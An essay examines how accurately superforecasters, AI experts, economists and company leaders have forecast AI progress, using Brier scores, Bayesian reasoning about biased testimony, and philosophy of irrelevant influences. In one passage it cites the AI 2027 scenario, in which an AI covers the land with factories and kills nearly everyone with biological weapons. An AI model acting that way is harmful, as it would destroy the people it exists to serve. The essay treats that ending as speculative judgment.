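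The simplest version of the explanation doesn't quite fit the tournament results, though. Superforecasters went from 5 to 2.5 percent, as if the arguments had a likelihood ratio of about one half. The same ratio would have moved AI experts from 25 to 14 percent, but their median didn't change. If the figures are right, the groups started from different estimates and also disagreed about what the arguments showed. With so few AI experts in the sample, the mismatch could also be noise.

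Better support comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that people in the tournament who gave high estimates of the danger from AI also gave high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Arguments about AI can't explain that, but a general belief that the world is fragile could, and people would bring that belief to any debate about AI. Some people may also just tend to give higher estimates.

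Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views when there was little risk of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This fits the second explanation, but Bayes' rule could produce the same pattern, because questions about the next few years come with plenty of data, which pulls people together whatever they believed at first. The worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is harder to explain if they were listening carefully.

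Two other writers think the disagreement is narrower than a difference in lifelong beliefs. Coey attributes most of it to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. AI Frontiers traces the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions, each with predictions that people can already test. If they are right, evidence on those points should bring economists and technologists closer together, even if the two groups never agree about how the world usually works. The 2023 study can't settle this because its participants forecast catastrophe, not growth.

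### Distrust, loyalty and wording

People might also ignore a good argument because they distrust the person making it or because their own group rejects it. They might instead be answering different questions. Each explanation suggests a different remedy.

| Why the gap persists | What should narrow it |
|---|---|
| Weak arguments and different starting beliefs | Strong new evidence |
| Distrust of the other side's sources | The same evidence from a source both sides trust |
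| Group loyalty | Private answers, or respected members changing their minds |
| Different readings of the question | A more precise question |

Distrust can leave people almost unmoved by a strong argument. Suppose AI specialists would have an 80 percent chance of finding a convincing case for explosive growth if it were coming, and a 10 percent chance if it weren't. Hearing such a case would then have a likelihood ratio of 8, enough to raise a listener's probability of explosive growth from 5 to 30 percent. But if the listener thinks there is an even chance that these specialists are advocates, who would find a convincing case 80 percent of the time whatever the truth, the chance of hearing one when no explosive growth is coming rises to 45 percent. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.8, and the listener's probability rises only from 5 to 9 percent.

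McCluskey met many superforecasters who suspected that recent progress in AI was more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The skeptics in the 2023 study said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views where theory hadn't. We would expect this if they distrusted the theorists, but also if they trusted them and found the theory weak. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing people identical arguments under different authors' names.

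The evidence for group loyalty is mixed. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' median estimates for the arrival date of advanced AI shrank by 38 percent, which could reflect either pressure to conform or shared information. The spread among AI experts grew by 35 percent, whereas group loyalty should have reduced it, although only nine experts gave dates. One participant thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another said that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, which seem unlikely to inspire much loyalty.

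In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's explanation is that if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something important. It thinks this is more likely than people waiting for others in their group to change their minds first because they fear losing their place in it.

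Wording affects forecasts. In Hadshar's figures, superforecasters gave a 21 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, but only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070 when the survey defined it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Wording affects members of the public far more. According to a comment under the institute's announcement, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, who were used to probabilities or already had opinions.

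Question wording mostly changes how far apart the groups' forecasts are, not which group's are higher. Superforecasters gave lower numbers than AI experts on both versions of the growth question and on AGI by 2070. Participants in the 2023 study had eight weeks to discuss a detailed definition of catastrophe but still finished almost 20 percentage points apart.

Neither study varied who presented an argument or compared private answers with public ones, so they can't separate distrust and loyalty from honest disagreement about weak evidence. Participants couldn't settle the matter by pointing to their records either, because short-run accuracy turned out to have almost no relation to views on long-run risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

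Forecasters sometimes respond to events after arguments have failed to persuade them. In its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that, within nine months, superforecasters and experts had both raised their expectations of AI's impact. This fits the theory that people were waiting for better evidence. But when the institute asked a few tournament participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

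Hearing the other side's reasons can even make people less willing to change their estimates. Before the tournament, Scott Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33 percent, far above either group's estimate. He writes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he felt tempted to defer to the participants when he pictured them as unnamed experts. Then he read McCluskey's account of what they had said and recognized arguments he had long considered bad. He lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25 percent, and might have lowered it further if he had seen only their numbers.

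## Which groups have been more accurate so far

A forecaster's shares, friends and professional training are reasons to suspect a forecast, but no one can know whether it was wrong until its date arrives. Events should have lagged behind technologists' forecasts if profiting from AI makes them expect too much, and outpaced the forecasts of superforecasters and economists if those groups rely too heavily on the past.

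### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared distance between a probability and what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is again 1 or 0. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to AI winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the penalty is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. Experts in the field had said 8.6 percent, which scores 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

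Because the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they believe. A person who believes an event has a 30 percent chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they say 30 percent, and 0.25 if they say 10 or 50 percent.

One terrible score proves little, because events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about one time in 43. The score also doesn't show whether the forecast was too high or too low. To find bias, we need to check whether the errors across many questions are mostly in the same direction.

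### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Olympiad question came from the Forecasting Research Institute's persuasion tournament. The institute has now scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and four of them produced the biggest surprises about AI. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
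| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we count all four events as having happened, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both groups underestimated the probability of these events, the superforecasters by more.

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The overall result was close partly because superforecasters were more accurate on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed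 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made the specialists more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Superforecasters seem to doubt new technologies in general, which is a good habit in most years but led them to underestimate progress in AI.

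Neither group's members beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts would have helped much more than working out which group to believe.

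The ranking from an earlier contest is less certain, because two accounts of it agree only that experts and forecasters both underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked forecasters to predict AI's scores on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt himself and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best. By the second year, machine learning researchers' predictions had improved, but superforecasters' were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), reviewing the same contest, reports that the experts underpredicted by more than the forecasters did.

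Whether forecasters appear biased can depend on the choice of questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 resolved questions for Open Philanthropy. The Metaculus crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When pooled, the errors showed no bias in either direction. Prieto doubted that some of these questions measured AI progress at all. For example, one concerned supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

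### Benjamin Todd's scoring

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization that gives career advice, and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He therefore belongs to one of the communities being judged and had his own reputation at stake. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of events with earlier forecasts. His main questions were these:

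| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd, well above every group's average: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
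| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Every error in the table is in the same direction. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts were more accurate but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

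The mathematics forecast was the furthest off, by 28 years. It came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. An earlier survey in the same series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had warned that its participants had no unusual skill at forecasting, although their familiarity with the technology made them worth asking. Williams reports that a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude has since also proved the Riemann hypothesis. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress. When he did so in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, called the prediction "pure fantasy".

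Todd did badly on this question too. He had given a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which scores 0.16. The panel scored far better than Todd largely because its question allowed 13 more years, and its members may have been just as surprised by how soon it happened.

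### Did the choice of questions help his side?

Many of the questions on Todd's list came from LEAP, which had asked them before anyone knew the answers, so he didn't design the list to make superforecasters look bad. But most of the table covers benchmarks and revenue, the measures on which AI has moved fastest. Todd also mentions that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. If he had given those two questions the same weight as the others, superforecasters would have looked better.

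Some of the benchmarks are also less reliable than they appear. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate between about 15 and 58 percent. The experts' forecasts were too low, but the claim that AI reached 33 percent five years early depends on only a few problems.

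A survey of people who expected rapid AI progress is a useful check on Todd. Epoch AI and two partner organizations scored predictions about 2025 from 421 people recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. If their community exaggerates AI's progress, their forecasts should be too high.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
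|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey respondents' forecasts were too high on one benchmark, too low on two, and almost exactly right on FrontierMath. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, although the survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure. They most clearly overestimated how much other people would worry about AI, perhaps because they think about it so much themselves.

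Their FrontierMath forecast compares well with Todd's. He made his in August 2025, months after theirs, and expected a lower score a year later. He says he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

### One trend, many questions

Most rows in these tables depend on how fast AI models improved during the same two years, so they aren't independent tests. Epoch AI suggests that a single "capability" factor may explain much of the correlation between benchmarks, and better models also bring in more revenue.

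If *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, together they provide as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent questions.

| Correlation | 6 questions are worth | 100 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

If the six questions in Todd's main table are correlated at 0.5, they provide less information than two independent questions would, and adding 94 more like them would hardly help. The results mostly depended on whether AI progress would speed up after 2024 and stay fast. It did, so people who lean toward fast progress did well, but they would have done badly on nearly every question if progress had slowed. Forecasts from other periods add more information, so the 2021 and 2022 contests are more useful than their few questions suggest. Forecasters in those contests also expected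 too little progress on benchmarks. Together, the three periods are decent evidence that superforecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, but they amount to only perhaps three or four independent observations.

### Kokotajlo and Amodei

Daniel Kokotajlo has the best-known individual forecasting record. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024.

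| Year | Totally correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Totally incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* rates 19 of 35 predictions totally correct, with the share falling from 78 percent in the first year to 44 percent in the third. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and several scores changed after Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, saw them.

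Kokotajlo expected some developments later than they happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another of his co-authors, notes that he expected American restrictions on chip exports in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. Both came in late 2022. He also wrongly expected a rise in AI propaganda.

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is impressive, but it can't be given a Brier score because it contains no probabilities. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he explains that he was guessing at a plausible continuation of each year and was never confident of every detail. Some of the 35 predictions may also have been easy, and we don't know how many an ordinary AI researcher would have got right in 2021.

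*AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's judgment because it was famous before its predictions came due. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that computing power had grown mostly on pace, except perhaps in the largest training run. Todd reports that events overall have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario. At 80 percent, something the scenario puts two years away takes two and a half. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

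In his most famous forecast, made in March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within 12, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*. The six-month deadline passed in September 2025. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of *2025 in AI predictions* thought that Amodei was probably wrong but that the true figure might be quite high. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

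The forecast came true at Amodei's own company within 18 months of when he made it, though other companies may still be well short of it. Judged as a yes-or-no question with his original deadline, the forecast was wrong.

Amodei's forecast took up to three times as long to come true as its outer deadline allowed. Todd calls errors like this small, and a year's delay does look small beside a survey that was wrong by 28 years. But if company leaders are typically a year late, their prediction of AGI within two years means about three years, whereas if they typically need three times as long as they say, it means six. Short-range forecasts don't show which pattern holds, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone planning around longer-range ones.

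### Remembering the winners

Suppose 1,000 people each make three bold predictions, and each prediction has a 10 percent chance of coming true by luck. About 100 people will get the first one right, ten will get the first two right, and one will get all three. We will hear much more about that person than about the other 999.

This is a problem for the popular claim that people who worried early about AI have been proved right. Dylan Matthews, who works for their main funder, Coefficient Giving, makes this claim in the title of *The AI people have been right a lot*. Williams, who has no such tie and doubts that superintelligence is imminent, also thinks the record on capabilities favors them. But his two examples, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and the superforecasters' 2.3 percent, are one side's most celebrated success and the other's worst result on the four AI questions. The averages of 9.7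 and 24.6 percent support the same conclusion, but less dramatically.

Anyone who prefers failures can find a list of those too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The four misses all expected too much:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI making radiologists obsolete
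- Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025
- Amodei on code

The site collects "the loudest public predictions about AI". People get attention by predicting that something extraordinary will happen soon, so the site's list was as likely as the skeptics' lists of failed technologies to fill up with overestimates.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI by 2027. Three predictions were on track, four were open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. LEAP avoids the problem of selecting forecasters after seeing who was right, because it fixed its panel in advance and will score everyone on it.

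### The economy

The forecasts that can be checked so far are about what AI can do and how much AI companies earn. Most forecasts of economic transformation haven't come due. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. US unemployment was 4.2 percent when Anthropic surveyed its staff in August, and Acemoglu observed in July that national productivity statistics didn't yet show AI's influence.

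An ordinary economy in 2026 fits almost everyone's forecasts, since every group in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected ordinary growth around 2030. It therefore can't show that the economists understood AI better.

| Forecast | Who made it | When we can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 17.1% in 2030, implied by survey answers | Median Anthropic employee | 2030 |
| Unemployment of 10–20% within five years | Amodei | About 2030 |
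| Productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years | Acemoglu | About 2034 |
| Growth of 3.5% if AI progress is rapid | Median economist | 2050 |
| Growth of 5.3% if AI progress is rapid | Median AI expert | 2050 |

The first two will be fairly easy to judge because they are so far from normal. Acemoglu's is harder. His estimate adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel's adds 0.68. If productivity growth varies by about one point from year to year for unrelated reasons, it would take about 11 years of data for the gap between the two estimates to be twice the statistical error. A couple of years of good or bad productivity figures therefore can't show whether Acemoglu is right.

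Revenue is the main economic measure that has surprised people so far, by coming in higher than they expected. But $100 billion a year is only about a third of one percent of American GDP, and spending on AI doesn't measure how much more its buyers produce. Williams thinks skeptics can accept the whole record on capabilities and still argue that AI will change society slowly. The evidence is consistent with that view, but we would also expect to see the same evidence shortly before a fast transformation if AI has to pass some threshold before it can do most jobs.

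The first forecasts of AGI itself can be checked sooner. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports this forecast and is skeptical of it. Hadshar reports forecasts from the 2022 tournament for a less demanding milestone, a system able to pass a two-hour Turing test and several other trials. The median superforecaster expected such a system in 2060, and the median AI expert in 2046.

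Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1 percent and AI experts at 9 percent. If he does, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83, both poor scores. If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.01.

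## Whether a forecaster's bias weakens the forecaster's argument

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim only because of where the belief in it came from. In MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), Matthew Graves gives the example of two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. We can mock either of them for being a clown, but only the second clown's claim implies 0 = 1. Mockery works equally well against true and false claims, so it can't help us tell them apart.

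People on every side of the AI debate explain beliefs by their origins. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who divides people who fear AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, who attributes his own worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed". Even if Hinton is right about himself, his mood is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

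In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators. This argument need not commit the same fallacy, because an employee's reliability matters a great deal if we are taking their word for something.

### Arguments and testimony

A forecaster's bias is a reason to discount their testimony, but it doesn't weaken their argument. An AI company employee might argue that AI can complete longer software tasks every few months, and that at this rate it will soon do a month's work alone. Anyone can look up the measurements and question the extrapolation. If the employee instead says, "I've seen our next model, and AGI is two years away," outsiders can only decide how far to trust that testimony.

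Graves puts this by saying that argument "screens off" authority. In symbols,

P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument).

We can judge how likely a claim is from the argument for it, without considering who made it, only if we can assess every step and know that the speaker has left out nothing important. Few readers of AI forecasts can do both, so the speaker usually still matters somewhat.

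Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a forecaster's testimony for bias. Suppose we give short timelines a 20 percent chance, and a forecaster who works at an AI company would predict them with probability 0.9 if they are true and 0.6 if they are false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the prediction raises our odds from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a probability of 27 percent. If the forecaster's probability of predicting short timelines when they are false were 0.2 instead, the same prediction would raise our probability to 53 percent.

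| Chance of predicting short timelines if they are false | Likelihood ratio | Our 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 20% |

In the last row, the forecaster would say the same thing whatever the truth, so the forecast gives us no reason to move above or below 20 percent. Similarly, a salesman's enthusiasm would suggest that the product is bad only if salesmen were more enthusiastic about bad products than good ones, though people often treat it as a bad sign.

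A biased forecaster's prediction is more informative when it goes against their bias. The forecaster with a 0.6 probability of predicting short timelines even if they are false would predict long timelines with probability 0.1 if short ones are true and 0.4 if they are false. Hearing that forecaster predict long timelines should lower our probability of short ones from 20 percent to about 6. Ege Erdil's long timeline at the launch of Mechanize was a forecast of this kind.

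Many biased forecasters can together provide strong evidence, but only if they judge independently. Ten independent predictions of short timelines, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise their probability from 20 percent to over 93 percent, because if short timelines were false, we would expect about four of the ten forecasters to predict longer ones. If all ten hold the same shares and repeat the same colleague's opinion, their predictions count as one, and the probability should rise only to 27 percent. The near-unanimity of Anthropic's staff about AI's progress by 2030 lies somewhere between these cases.

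The second figure is the harder one to estimate, because we would need to know how often people in the same position predicted rapid progress that then failed to happen. Someone who relies only on a feeling that technologists are untrustworthy can choose any figure, and so justify any discount.

### Sound arguments, selectively shown

A biased author can mislead readers with only true premises by choosing which ones to show. Suppose ten findings bear on whether AGI is near. Each has a 60 percent chance of suggesting that AGI is near if it is, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't.

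The same three findings can be weaker evidence when an advocate chose them. Suppose there are ten independent findings, each with a 60 percent chance of suggesting that AGI is near if it is, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. If a neutral author picks three at random and all three suggest that AGI is near, the likelihood ratio is (0.6 ÷ 0.4)³, or about 3.4, so a reader who began at 20 percent should move to 46 percent. If an advocate reads all ten and publishes three that suggest AGI is near, the reader learns only that at least three such findings exist. That happens 99 percent of the time if AGI is near and 83 percent of the time if it isn't, so the ratio is only about 1.2 and the reader should move to 23 percent.

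Rather than discount the advocate, though, the reader would do better to look up the other seven. If six of the ten suggest that AGI is near, the reader should move to 36 percent. If only the advocate's three do, the reader should drop to about 5 percent. Suspecting an author of bias is therefore a good reason to search for missing evidence. Readers can easily do this with published benchmarks but not with a company's unreleased models, so we should discount arguments from secret evidence almost as heavily as we discount testimony.

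Skeptics select in the same way when they list only the technologies that failed.

### Data and judgment in *AI 2027*

A forecast such as *AI 2027* combines guesses that depend on the forecaster with measurements that anyone can check. Separating the two shows where bias could enter.

| Input | Data or judgment |
|---|---|
| How long a software task AI can complete now | Data, measured by METR |
| How fast that length has grown | Data, but the forecaster chooses which years to count |
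| How much computing power companies will have | Data up to the present, then projection |
| How long a task AI must manage before it can automate AI research | Judgment |
| How much automation would speed up research | Mostly judgment, though METR has begun to measure it at Anthropic |
| What a superintelligent AI would do to people | Judgment |

The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on which years are measured. According to METR's figures, which Williams cites, the length of certain software tasks that AI completes half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. The table shows how many months it would take to reach two possible thresholds for automating research if AI can now complete tasks that take a person 20 hours.

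| Task AI must manage | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A month's work (160 hours) | 10.5 | 21 |
| A year's work (2,000 hours) | 23 | 47 |

Two forecasters could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether automated research is less than one year away or almost four. A forecaster who wants AGI to be near can choose the recent trend and the lower threshold, and defend both choices, without falsifying anything. A reader who distrusts that forecaster can keep the data and substitute another doubling time or threshold, which is much more useful than rejecting the whole forecast.

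The end of the story contains hardly any data. Pinker quotes the darker of its outcomes, in which an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Details like these make a scenario vivid, but each one makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. If a story needs five steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 33 percent chance. Its authors could fairly reply that AI might defeat people in many other ways, so some catastrophe is more likely than this one, but how much more likely is also a judgment.

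### Beliefs owed to a graduate school

Forecasters also have to decide what to do when they discover a possible source of bias in themselves. Philosophers have studied this problem under the name "irrelevant influences", often starting with G. A. Cohen's story about his own education.

In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, essentially on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. Analytic statements are true because of what their words mean, as in "all bachelors are unmarried", while the truth of synthetic ones depends on how the world is. Those trained at Harvard tended to reject the distinction, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he believed in it because he had gone to Oxford, which disturbed him. An economist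 who nearly took a job at an AI company could have the same worry about their own growth forecast.

The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, imagines believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. An engineer who expects AGI soon after watching an unreleased model do good research is in a similar position. One who expects it soon because all their colleagues do is in a position closer to Cohen's.

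White argues that Cohen should be troubled because intelligent people at Harvard had considered the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. This disagreement would be just as troubling if Cohen had never thought about his choice of school. If White is right, economists who already know that well-informed technologists disagree with them learn nothing more by reflecting on their own training.

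Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that a belief can be suspect even when nobody disagrees with it. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into holding it, their agreement would not be reassuring. She thinks disagreement and irrelevant influences both matter because they can be evidence of error.

In her main example, you take part in an experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half of the participants saw subliminal messages that made them find the data compelling, but they won't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably answer, "Pet therapy does work, and I believe that it does, so I wasn't in that half." Suppose the data had raised your confidence from 50 to 90 percent. If there is an even chance that your reading of the data was worthless, your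 confidence should fall to about 70 percent.

Vavova concludes from this that, in general, you should revise your confidence to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments that led you to it. She rejects a stricter rule that would require you to revise whenever you lacked independent proof of your own reliability. White had objected to that sort of rule because hardly any belief would survive it.

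Her rule gives different verdicts on different versions of Cohen's story:

- If he thinks the two schools are equally good at finding philosophical truth, he should lose confidence, because one of them must be misleading its students and it could be his.
- If he has reason to think that Harvard's students were under the spell of a charismatic professor and Oxford's were not, he can keep his belief.

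Under this rule, an Anthropic employee who learns that the staff expect much more AI progress than the public does can't explain the gap by saying that the staff are right. The employee needs a reason that doesn't assume fast progress, such as their colleagues' record on forecasts that have already come due. The economist also needs an independent reason, and can't cite economists' understanding of bottlenecks if the two groups disagree about how much bottlenecks matter. A good record of forecasting productivity would be such a reason, but economists don't have one.

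The rule doesn't specify how far to revise a forecast or in which direction. Vavova admits that people sometimes can't correct for an influence because they don't know how it affected them. A forecaster who knows that their shares bias them toward short timelines can move their predicted date later. One who knows that their background affects their forecast, but not how, should probably keep the same central date and widen the range around it.

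Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational opinion, which weakens some worries about the influence of schools and communities. A forecaster who trusts historical base rates and another who trusts recent trends might both be reasonable, even if each learned the habit from their teachers. But Vavova points out that people can break their own standards. An economist who usually insists on base rates but ignores them for AI would still have reason to worry, as would a rationalist who demands numerical evidence from others but accepts a favorite blogger's claims without it.

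A forecaster's background can also be an advantage. Brinkerhoff, in *Not So Irrelevant*, connects irrelevant influences to standpoint epistemology, which holds that a person's place in society can help them know things that others miss. If someone works at an AI company, we therefore have one reason to trust them less and another to trust them more, and we can't tell from the job title which is stronger.

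### Judging the believers

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued in 2016 that people should judge the believers in superintelligence as well as their argument. He published the talk as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), and it begins with the argument, which he takes from Nick Bostrom and breaks into six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so machines could in principle do what it does.
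3. Many kinds of mind are possible, including some far more intelligent than ours.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work and redesign itself at the speed of electronics.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

If all six are true, an AI that reaches human level could soon far surpass people. According to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), Cegłowski called the idea "somewhat silly, and full of unwarranted assumptions". One of his objections was that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. Graves answered that an AI could hire someone online to do it.

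Cegłowski then considered the people making the argument. (Roughly) Daily's *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains* (2023) reproduces his example of visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. On the "inside view", you examine their reasons, and after an hour you might find them irresistible. On the "outside view", you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and conclude that you are talking to a cult. Cegłowski preferred the outside view. Many believers in superintelligence are so clever that they can "argue you into the ground", he said, so losing an argument to them is weak evidence that they are right.

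Graves agreed that we should start out doubting ideas that look cranky, and that most people who expected the world to change completely have been wrong. But he thought taking the outside view would lead us to reject every unusual claim that was true. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost. If Norman Borlaug, whose crops are credited with preventing mass famine, had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people taking the outside view would have dismissed him along with everyone else who made such claims.

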